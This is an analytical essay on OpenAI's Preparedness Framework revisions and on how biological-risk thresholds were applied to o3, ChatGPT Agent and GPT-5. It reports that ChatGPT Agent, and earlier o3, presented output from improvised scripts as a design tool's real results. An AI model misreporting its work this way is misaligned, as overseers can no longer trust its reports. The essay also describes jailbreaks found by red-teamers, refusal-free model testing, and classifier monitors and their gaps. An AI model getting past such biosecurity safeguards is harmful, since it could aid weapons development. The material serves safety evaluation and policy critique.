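At Critical, safeguards have to be sufficient during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for such safeguards, so it added an interim rule that it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For biology, it also committed to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

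As worded, the 2025 halt is stricter than the 2023 rule. The 2023 rule let OpenAI continue developing a Critical model if mitigations brought the risk down to High, and it exempted work that made the model safer. The 2025 halt has no such exemption. But it lasts only until OpenAI writes the missing safeguards standard, after which development can resume under the safeguards the standard requires.

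Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical capabilities and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. He also argued that a pause has to come before a model reaches Critical, because the dangerous model already exists by the time tests confirm the capability. OpenAI partly accepts this in the 2025 text, which says that models "forecasted to reach" Critical also need extreme caution and additional safeguards during development.

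Forecasts depend on testing during training, but OpenAI promised less of this testing in the second version of the framework than in the first. In the first version, OpenAI committed to evaluating models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. The second version requires tests before deployment, and adds an earlier checkpoint only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. Without that checkpoint, a model might not be tested until development is over, when a requirement to halt development would be of little use.

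The revision also made outside checks optional. In the 2023 text, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group, or when leadership or the board asked. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and they are available.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. The April 2025 version was still in force on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical grade, in cybersecurity.

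### The loss of Low and Medium

The second version has no tiers below High. OpenAI explained that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This explanation is fair in one respect, since OpenAI could release models rated either Low or Medium under the first version.

Mowshowitz accepted that the lower tiers did little, but was sorry to lose them because they had helped people think about how capable a model was. He had used them to place models on a numerical scale, with Low as 1 and Critical as 4, and had rated an early version of GPT-4 Turbo about 1.7 for CBRN threats.

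The April 2025 revision made OpenAI's judgments harder to follow from outside. When OpenAI rated o1 Medium, it told the public that the model could help experts with known threats. Under the revised framework, a model that helps experts considerably and one that helps nobody could receive the same verdict of not having reached High. Readers have to work out the difference from the test scores.

### The 2021 baseline

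In 2023, OpenAI compared models with "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines, but set no date for that baseline, so it could shift as new models came out. Each new model might add only a little to what people could already get from the previous one or from a competitor's. A tester could therefore keep finding that the latest model made no meaningful difference, even as the total help available to a novice grew.

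Fixing the comparison at 2021 prevents this. A model that lets novices create a known threat is High, even if other products do the same, if novices could not have created it with the tools available in 2021.

However, the comparison is hard to run. Researchers who test novices in a laboratory usually give the control group the internet as it is at the time, which now includes AI-written material and search engines that answer questions with AI. Such a study compares a new model with what is already available, so it may understate the difference that the definition of High refers to.

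### Nuclear and chemical threats

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of its graded categories and into a new group of "research categories", for dangers it thinks it cannot yet measure or that do not meet its criteria for close tracking. It reasoned that basic facts about nuclear weapon design are public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and fissile material and specialized equipment are hard to get. It could not study the subject fully without classified information. OpenAI grouped radiological weapons with nuclear ones, although it called their risks "related but distinct" and expected nuclear risks to be much more severe.

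A model that enabled someone with basic training to build a radiological weapon would have been rated High in 2023 but has no grade now. OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen safeguards and consult the US government. Mowshowitz, who considers biology by far the biggest of the four threats, said he could accept the change. He was surprised, though, that OpenAI and the government had not yet solved the problem of classified information.

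The graded category still includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI uses biological results to judge both kinds of threat. It does this even though it promised to build safeguards against both. Biological threats are more severe, which is a good reason to test biology first, but it does not show that a biological score predicts chemical ability. Making a toxic compound and growing a pathogen require different skills, and a model could be better at one than the other. A finding that a model is below High "in biology and chemistry" may therefore rest on no chemical evidence.

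### The clause on rivals

The revision also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a release would raise risk worldwide and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This argument is partly convincing for known threats, because a terrorist who can get the same instructions from an unguarded model has little need for a guarded one.

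To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor's release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce what it is doing. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to show that they are.

Mowshowitz understood the reasoning and especially liked the public announcement, but he wanted OpenAI to be required to name the other company and say what it was doing. He worried that the clause would be an easy excuse, particularly if the competitor's model was much weaker. He also saw that two companies might each accuse the other of recklessness. He suggested that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the competitor's and that OpenAI took every precaution the competitor did.

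The clause fits poorly with the 2021 baseline. OpenAI does not count other companies' products when it grades a model, but it does when it decides how much protection the model needs, so a crowded market can reduce the required protection without lowering the grade. The Safety Advisory Group has to consider those products even in ordinary cases where nobody invokes the clause.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

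On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document has three CBRN tiers, numbered rather than named. Tier 2 has almost exactly the 2025 wording for High, including its references to novices and the 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 has the wording for Critical. Tier 1 combines the old Low with part of the old Medium, both of which the revision had removed. It covers models that offer little more than public information and those that give experts minor help.

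OpenAI added examples that the Preparedness Framework lacks. One Tier 2 example is information similar to what a person could get by talking directly with specialists. For Tier 3, OpenAI lists the discovery of new agents and a model that carries out the full process from design and acquisition to production and deployment. The second Tier 3 example goes further than the accompanying definition, which requires a model to complete only the engineering or synthesis. If OpenAI used that example as the test, a model that could make an agent unaided but could not release it would not reach Tier 3.

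The lower boundary is also unclear in the examples. Troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance belong to Tier 1, while Tier 2 includes information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". OpenAI's four automated tests for High mostly measure troubleshooting, so a good score could fit either description.

The new document sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore has to assess more dangers, although the text of the two upper tiers is unchanged. The new document's table of tiers has no column for consequences and no equivalent of the halt. Instead, OpenAI says that it will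 not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it may approve further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing for "appropriate safety margins".

The April 2025 tiers therefore survive, for now, in two documents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from 2023, which is broadly true of the biological definition of Critical but not of High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It described changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, without mentioning the biological tiers. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still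 working on a framework for its new training practices.

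## o3: judged under both versions of the framework

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model newer than o1. The company judged two versions of it seven weeks apart, one under each version of the framework. The first was an early version optimized for browsing, which powered deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for CBRN threats in its system card of February 25, 2025. It released the finished o3 on April 16, a day after revising the framework, along with a smaller model called o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the company's Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High.

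### Deep research: Medium, but close to High

OpenAI gave the same reason for this Medium rating as for o1's: the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This time it also warned that several of its biology tests, which it did not name, indicated that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future" and urged others to prepare, for instance by improving the physical security of dangerous materials.

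The most likely candidates are the tests on which deep research did well. On the long written questions about biological threats, the non-refusing version scored above 20% on every stage of an attack. With browsing, it scored 62% on the virology questions, 21 points more than GPT-4o. On the tacit knowledge test, deep research scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it, above the 63% for a strong individual expert but below the expert consensus score of 80%. The main evidence against a High rating was the open-ended ProtocolQA test, on which deep research scored at most 28%, compared with 42% for the median expert.

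A model that browses can also look up the answers to a published test. OpenAI had never published the tacit knowledge questions, and the virology set didn't have this problem either. On the published tests, browsing raised the launched version's scores by no more than three percentage points, so copied answers probably explain little of its performance.

OpenAI also consulted outside experts, who looked at the test results and used the model briefly. They thought deep research would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This is the card's most direct statement about novices, but it is an opinion and does not cover talented novices.

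### A test of novel design

The deep research card also describes an exercise in which experts from the firm Signature Science probed the non-refusing version for help with the conceptual design of new biological threats. An analysis of 31 scenarios found none that reached High or Critical. OpenAI had not published a result of this kind for o3-mini, and it reported this one only in the card's text, not in the table of biological tests.

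The experts saw deep research as a meaningful improvement over o1. They told OpenAI that o1 was good at gathering relevant knowledge, while deep research could connect knowledge from separate sources and apply it in a new way. But deep research still could not produce an answer that they judged both novel and technically feasible.

This is direct but limited evidence about Critical. Even if the 31 scenarios were a random sample of what an expert might ask, a model that succeeded about 9% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing all 31. OpenAI did not publish how many experts there were or how they told a High answer from a Critical one. The exercise may also have set a stricter standard than the definition, because Critical requires only that the model enable an expert, and an expert can discard unworkable ideas.

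### The finished o3: below High

In April, OpenAI again found that the model could help experts reproduce a known threat, and it repeated its warning about novices almost word for word. The warning still referred to "our high risk threshold", although OpenAI had redefined that threshold the day before. The warning also fitted the new definition, because its February version had already described High in terms of novices and known threats. OpenAI seems to have thought of High this way before it changed the official text.

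| Test | Deep research, February | o3, April | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | Above 20% at every stage, non-refusing version | Above 20% at every stage, helpful-only version | None given |
| Virology, single choice | 55% launched, 62% non-refusing, both with browsing | 59% | 40%, average |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 28% at best | At least 42% but below 54% for the helpful-only version with browsing; below 42% for the others | 42% median, 54% consensus |
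| Tacit knowledge | 68% to 72% | Above 63%, but no higher than 80% | 63% strong individual, 80% consensus |
| BioLP-Bench | Above the baseline | Not reported | 38.4% |
| WMDP Biology, a published test of hazardous knowledge | 90% with browsing | Not reported | None given |
| Novel design | None of 31 scenarios at High or Critical | Not reported | None |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that these results seem to suggest that o3 had dangerous biological capabilities and certainly don't rule them out. He wrote that o3 matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on every test after the long written questions, and that OpenAI never explained why it still judged the model safe. He is right that OpenAI gave no explanation, but his summary of the scores holds for tacit knowledge only if o3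 is compared with individual experts, since it did not beat the consensus. On ProtocolQA, only one version of o3 reached even the median expert's score.

The virology result was probably stronger than it looked. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) noted in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and o1 both scored 59% in the single-choice format, which suggests that this easier format could no longer distinguish between them. SecureBio tested both models in the harder format that OpenAI later adopted, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Under OpenAI's 2026 thresholds, o3 would have passed the virology test but failed ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge test.

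A mixed result like that calls for judgment, and OpenAI did not say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues, one of whom had earlier criticized the o1 results, compared the o3 card with reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found the same omission in those. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and the researchers suggested that it publish them. Without them, readers can see that o3 scored below the expert consensus on two tests, but not whether that is why OpenAI rated it below High.

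The US government's AI institute also tested o3's biological capabilities before release, and its British counterpart tested the model's chemical and biological capabilities. OpenAI published neither set of findings in the card. All four of OpenAI's own reported tests were biological.

Because o3 was rated below High, the framework did not require a Safeguards Report. OpenAI still added a monitor, a separate reasoning model that can block answers about biological and chemical weapons. Testers had spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous help and had flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but four of them (98.7%). The simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those. The warning about novices still had practical consequences, because the 2025 framework calls for staff to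 start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

### Why the verdicts differ

OpenAI's rating in February was Medium. In April, OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach High. The definitions, the model and the tests had all changed in between.

The change in definitions is enough to explain the new label. OpenAI's central finding about experts was the same in both cards. It led OpenAI to rate deep research Medium in February, but by April the framework had no Medium tier. If OpenAI had released o3 a week earlier, the published evidence would have supported another Medium rating. Readers who check the February card online may miss this because the web version now contains a table of the April 2025 thresholds. The original has no such table, and OpenAI rated deep research by the 2023 tiers.

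The new definition of High had less effect on the evidence. It uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, but this did not change the scores, because OpenAI compared its models with human experts and did not test novices who had only those tools.

The verdict sounds milder even though the model had improved. The clearest sign of improvement is ProtocolQA, where the best score rose from 28% to at least 42% on the same 108 questions. Some of that rise may come from better testing. In February the launched version of deep research outscored the non-refusing one, a hint that testing had not captured the non-refusing version's full ability. In April the non-refusing version of o3 with browsing came out ahead. Either way, OpenAI's evidence for High was stronger in April than in February, yet o3 remained below the High threshold.

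Changes to the tests explain little about the verdict on known threats. The four tests OpenAI kept had the same formats and the same expert baselines, where it reported them. It dropped BioLP-Bench and WMDP Biology, on which its models were already scoring well, but it had reasons to give both less weight. OpenAI had described ProtocolQA as more diverse and better verified than BioLP-Bench, and it considered WMDP contaminated because the questions were public.

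The missing design exercise is more important, because without it no published April result shows whether o3 could enable an expert to develop any novel threat, the condition for High that the revision had just removed. The model probably could not, since an early version had failed in all 31 scenarios not long before. But the published numbers are not enough to establish that o3 would have stayed below High under the old rules.

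### Whether the tiers form a ladder

OpenAI made no separate finding in April on whether o3 was Critical, so that verdict can only be inferred from its verdict on High. It wrote that it used biological tests as "indicators for High and Critical capabilities", and it reported four tests of how well a model answers questions about known threats and laboratory work.

This inference is valid if every model that meets the Critical threshold also meets the High threshold. If a model could meet Critical without meeting High, a finding below High would not rule out Critical, and OpenAI would need separate evidence to do so.

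For new weapons, the 2023 tiers did set successive levels of capability, and OpenAI also had the results of the design exercise for deep research. By April, it had removed the lower level and no longer reported the exercise.

Under the 2025 framework, a model could reach the Critical tier without reaching High, because giving an expert new ideas and coaching a novice are different abilities. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is useful to expert biologists but cannot coach anyone through laboratory work.

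In general-purpose models the two tend to improve together, but the deep research card contains a little evidence that they can improve at different rates. The Signature Science experts saw a clear advance over o1 in reasoning about new designs, but scores on the tests for High changed much less. Deep research beat earlier models only slightly on tacit knowledge, and o1's 59% on the virology questions falls between the scores of deep research's launched and non-refusing versions. This evidence is weak because it compares a few experts' impressions with results from a virology format that also didn't show o3's improvement over o1.

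Deep research's design answers are also evidence for a ladder. They fell short because none was both new and feasible, and judging feasibility probably draws on some of the same practical knowledge as troubleshooting. A model that knows too little about laboratory work to help a novice may also propose designs that would never work. But Critical assumes an expert is present. If most of a model's ideas are useless but one in fifty is excellent, an expert may be able to find the good one, while a novice could not. OpenAI's four tests would not detect such a model, because they use problems with known answers.

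The other route to Critical, working without human intervention, is more clearly a step above High, since a model that could make a known agent unaided could also help a novice make one. None of the four biological tests in the o3 card had the model operate laboratory equipment or order supplies, but OpenAI included indirect evidence from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks lasting about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. METR tested general autonomy rather than biology, but a model that fails half the time on tasks of that length is unlikely to complete a long engineering project unaided.

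OpenAI was probably right that o3 was not Critical, and it had better evidence than it cited. The February design exercise was more relevant to the expert clause than any test in the April card. OpenAI referred readers to the deep research card for its warning about novices and for a discussion of browsing, but did not mention the exercise. The exercise was also becoming less informative, since the experts had examined an early version of a model that later improved.

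OpenAI could rule out Critical for a model graded below High, but this reasoning would soon be unavailable for its newer models. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, although the agent performed similarly to o3 on the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*.

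## ChatGPT Agent: the first model treated as High

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on July 17, 2025. Its underlying model belongs to the same family as o3. The product combined deep research's multi-step searches with the ability of Operator, an earlier OpenAI tool, to click and type on websites. It could also run code with limited internet access and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive.

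OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had never done this before, though it had warned in June that a model would soon reach that level. It argued that its earlier models were already nearly at the High threshold, that ChatGPT Agent was slightly better, and that several minor improvements could together take a model over it. OpenAI did not claim to have shown that ChatGPT Agent met the definition of High.

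The Safety Advisory Group recommended the designation and judged the accompanying safeguards sufficient. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI had called a product safe because of its safeguards and not just because the model lacked dangerous abilities.

### The automated tests

OpenAI began with the four tests it had used for o3, and ChatGPT Agent did about as well as o3 had.

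| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Compared with earlier models | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | Above 20% at all five stages of an attack | o3 with browsing also above 20% at every stage | None given |
| Virology, single choice | Above 40% | No higher than earlier models | 40%, average |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Below 42% | The highest score so far | 42% median, 54% consensus |
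| Tacit knowledge | Above 63%, but no higher than 80% | o3 still the best a month later | 63% strong individual, 80% consensus |

ChatGPT Agent set a new high on only one of the four tests, ProtocolQA, and OpenAI had lowered the score it had to beat. In April, o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median expert. OpenAI then did more to keep answers found online from inflating the results, and o3's score fell below the expert median. By July, none of the models OpenAI compared matched the median expert. ProtocolQA therefore gave slightly less support for a High rating than it had in April, when OpenAI rated o3 below High.

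### What the experts found

The evidence for a real advance comes mostly from people who used the model. Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tried the helpful-only version through the ChatGPT website. They found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks where searching and combining sources helps little, and better on tasks where it helps a lot. OpenAI reported that the testers thought this ability gave the model some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

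The team entered its questions by hand, so it used small samples. For SecureBio's virology test, it picked 15 hard questions, which o3 got right in at most three of ten attempts, and 10 control questions that o3 always got right. ChatGPT Agent answered the controls correctly and failed the hard questions, as o3 had.

The team also tried ten questions from each of two unpublished tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. Partway through the testing, the product apparently stopped carrying out long sequences of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3, but those scores are probably a poor measure of what the model could do when it was working normally.

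ChatGPT Agent's clearest gain came on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of expertise that few scientists have. On ten questions that depend on a thorough search of the literature, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would have about a 5% chance of getting four or more right. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model, and OpenAI did not say whether o3 could browse in this comparison. The result is better evidence that ChatGPT Agent could find obscure information than that it understood more biology.

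SecureBio also gave the model practical computer tasks. It got a perfect score in nearly every run of a task that involves writing code to design DNA fragments. It partly succeeded on a task about acquiring a pathogen, and could get past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. Two virologists with long experience of dangerous human viruses then questioned it for about ten hours. They found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models did and could handle a complex, multi-part request in one go.

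OpenAI separately asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. Its answers to questions about protocols and troubleshooting were on average as good as a specialist's. It did worse when it had to carry out a task itself, perhaps partly because of technical glitches.

The seven thought ChatGPT Agent could help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields the most, by turning days of research into minutes. An undergraduate with some biology would still need laboratory skills and judgment. The model also got details wrong in ways that could set even someone with some experience back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

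These opinions could support either verdict. The definition of High sets no time limit, so a novice who is set back by months and then succeeds still counts. The experts were also predicting how novices would fare, and nobody had watched one try.

### The trial with novices

OpenAI ran a controlled trial with novices, but it tested the finished product, with its safeguards, rather than the underlying model. The company first checked the method on experienced testers with no background in biosafety, then had a vendor recruit contractors trained in scientific and technical fields other than biology.

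Participants had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT Agent and then took two one-hour quizzes, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other about anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating a biological threat. They could use ChatGPT Agent for one quiz, and for the other they had search engines and other resources but no AI chatbot. Answers earned partial credit based on how specific and complete they were.

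| Quiz | Average without ChatGPT Agent | Average with ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. They are so high because OpenAI tested whether the benefit was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, which it called a large effect, while most trials test for any effect at all. A p-value of 0.95 means that if the true benefit had been exactly 0.6 standard deviations, about 95% of such trials would have found a bigger benefit than this one did.

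The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a benefit that large, but not against a smaller one. The averages and margins in the table imply a benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation for abrin and none for anthrax. The abrin result is compatible with anything from no benefit to one of half a standard deviation.

Even a more precise trial of this kind could not have shown whether the model met the definition of High. If participants got little help, the model may have lacked the information or refused to provide it. An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months of persistent questioning that OpenAI expected a serious attempt at misuse to take. OpenAI still cited the quizzes as evidence that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous information bit by bit over many sessions, though the trial did not test this. A later computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift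 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

### What had changed since o3

Test scores alone do not explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High and o3 as below High. The expert baselines were the same as in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* three months earlier, and ChatGPT Agent scored better than o3 on only one of the four tests.

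The new tools explain a little more. SecureBio saw gains where the model had to find and combine information, and someone planning an attack would have to do a lot of that. But OpenAI had already tested deep research and o3 with browsing. The visual browser and the terminal were new, but the model did worst on tasks that required it to act rather than just answer questions.

The biggest change was in the standard of proof. In April, OpenAI concluded that o3 was below High because it had not seen enough evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. In July, it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent had crossed it either, but treated the uncertainty as a reason to apply the safeguards.

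OpenAI did not apply this reasoning to the models it was already selling. If small improvements can add up to a High model, the last model before ChatGPT Agent deserved the same scrutiny, yet the July card still describes o4-mini as not High in biology. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* agreed that the new model might be dangerous but argued that the same was true of o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

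The safeguards probably affected when OpenAI first treated a model as High. OpenAI had been working on them for more than a year, and in April it said it was investing more in them. A company has much less reason to avoid calling a model High once it has the protections that allow it to sell the model anyway.

### What the card says about Critical

OpenAI announced only its decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as High and did not explicitly rule out Critical. Readers could no longer infer from the rating that the model was below Critical, as they could with models rated below High.

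The most relevant evidence came from Signature Science, the firm that had tested whether deep research could help with new weapons. Its biosecurity and chemistry experts wrote scenarios to test whether ChatGPT Agent, without its safeguards, could help create new biological threats. They rated none of the resulting conversations Critical. OpenAI reported that the model could effectively pull together published work on modifying and creating threats, but the experts found that it gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous.

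This is more than OpenAI published for o3 but less than it did for deep research. This time it did not give the number of scenarios, and it mentioned only Critical. It may have left out High because of the new definitions.

More importantly, the July finding adds the word "dangerous", where the February finding was only about novel and feasible designs. The July finding would therefore still hold if the model had helped design something new and workable but fairly mild. It also compares the model with existing resources, which the definition of Critical does not.

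The evidence on the other route to Critical, in which a model works without human intervention, is indirect. In a test SecureBio was still developing, ChatGPT Agent was asked to generate protein sequences with a biological design tool. The model could not install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results, as o3 had done after similar failures. OpenAI's seven experts included design tools among the tasks on which the model performed less well. OpenAI did not report any test in which the model operated laboratory equipment.

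Some of these failures may have been glitches in an unfinished product, so they do not show that the model lacked the underlying ability. Still, a system that invents results when its software fails is far from able to engineer a pathogen unaided. OpenAI was very likely right not to treat ChatGPT Agent as Critical, although it never stated or explained that conclusion.

### The safeguards

OpenAI designed its protections around two main ways of misusing the model. In the first, the model helps a novice acquire or make a known biological threat and use it, which is the danger that defines High. In the second, the model helps an expert with a known threat. The 2025 framework has no tier for the second case, but the specialists OpenAI consulted considered it serious enough to guard against. Neither case includes an expert developing a new threat, although OpenAI's restrictions on designing and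 modifying biological agents would apply to some of that work.

As the first layer of protection, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give no detailed, practical help on dual-use topics, meaning legitimate research that someone could also misuse. In OpenAI's tests, training alone produced a safe answer 88% of the time on difficult prompts written by people with relevant PhDs, and 97% of the time on risky prompts resembling those from ordinary users. The figures for o4-mini were 78% and about 90%.

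The second layer is automated monitoring of every conversation. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user sees the response. The classifier caught 96% of biological content in OpenAI's test. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set that included examples an earlier version had missed. About a third of the items it flagged in that set were harmless, so some legitimate researchers will have answers blocked. OpenAI described no equivalent classifier for chemistry, although the High designation covers both fields.

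Human reviewers and automated systems also look for users who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It tested this process on two days of traffic from people it had hired to attack the safeguards, and staff identified and banned all of them. OpenAI also set up a team to fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly and a programme that pays selected researchers to find them. It planned to give vetted users in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version that would still refuse to help with weapons.

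Before launch, 16 testers with biosafety-related PhDs sent OpenAI 179 sets of conversations for review. Sixteen of these exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided the content was acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested early versions of the product and found seven universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of dangerous requests. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours but thought ChatGPT Agent was more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

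### The case for acting before proof

OpenAI staff publicly defended the decision. Boaz Barak, a researcher, acknowledged that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. He still thought that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). Keren Gu, a safety researcher, also said that OpenAI had activated the safeguards despite lacking definitive evidence.

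Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle to making biological weapons than nuclear ones, so safety depends more on how few people have the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. He said that ChatGPT Agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to a specialist's. He also said that in 2024 models may have only repeated what people could find with a search engine, but that this was no longer true.

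The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, also supported OpenAI. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, a consultant to the organisation, called this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies. Teran also praised the company for publishing so much about its tests and wanted other developers to do the same.

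The case for precaution is strong because leaving the safeguards off a dangerous model could lead to large numbers of deaths, while applying them to a harmless one would frustrate some biologists and incur unnecessary expense. Getting proof from a laboratory study would also take so long that OpenAI would probably be selling a more capable model by the time the results came in.

The argument gives less guidance on when precaution should begin. OpenAI named no score or finding that would have triggered the decision, and its point about small improvements could have justified acting in April or waiting until September. A precautionary rating can also mislead the public. Nolan's article said that High means the model can give novices meaningful assistance, but OpenAI had said it could not establish that.

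### Objections to the safeguards

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* focuses its criticism on whether the protections are good enough. It accepts that OpenAI showed its refusal training and monitor are "moderately robust" but expects sophisticated users to do better against them than the test results suggest. In its view, the weakest part of OpenAI's case is the assumption that nobody can keep bypassing the safeguards long enough to do harm.

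OpenAI conceded that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after the launch, but argued that finding one would be difficult and that it would probably learn of any that became public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) later reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during months of joint testing, and that monitoring would likely flag anyone trying to develop such an attack. This outside support answers part of the objection, though it comes from OpenAI's own account of the work.

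The analysis also describes bans as unlikely to stop anyone, because a banned user can open another account. OpenAI said it had measures against people who return or use several accounts, but it published no test of them. The two-day trial showed that staff could identify and ban attackers, but it did not show that staff could keep them from returning. UK AISI's view does not settle this either, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute's testers.

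The objection about theft has no published answer. OpenAI's card has only a short passage on protecting the model from theft, which lists general measures such as access controls and monitoring. According to the analysis, OpenAI never says outright whether it meets its own High standard for security, and the standard is too vague for outsiders to check such a claim.

Despite these criticisms, it rates OpenAI's work about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other AI company's. Its author is less worried about misuse through a company's own service than about stolen or misaligned models.

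Other commentators were concerned about who makes these decisions. Teran asked how OpenAI would vet researchers for the less restricted version, and how quickly it could detect and stop an attacker. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* warned that the public was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies to apply safeguards at all. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also said, within a few months of one another, that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

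## GPT-5: High again, and the evidence from novices

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT Agent. GPT-5 is a set of models. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains the decision to treat gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry in almost the same words the company had used for ChatGPT Agent in July. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and had chosen "a precautionary approach."

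OpenAI gave one new reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High, writing that it did so "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates, which might be more capable. It had argued earlier that several small improvements might already have taken ChatGPT Agent over the threshold. This time it described gpt-5-thinking as still "on the cusp", the phrase it had used in February about deep research. Taken literally, this means OpenAI thought the model had probably not reached High, and applied the safeguards to prepare for one that would.

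### Which models the decision covered

The designation applied to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the same model using extra computing power in parallel on each answer. OpenAI ran separate biology tests on the pro setting because the extra computing can raise scores and the model was already near the threshold.

OpenAI also applied safeguards to a smaller reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, without saying that it was treating that model as High. It trained the model to follow the same rules on biology and monitored all of its conversations. It did not extend these safeguards to the fast models, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini, or to the smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, and it did not explain this choice. The omission of the fast models is unsurprising, since they succeeded GPT-4o and its mini version, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low a year earlier.

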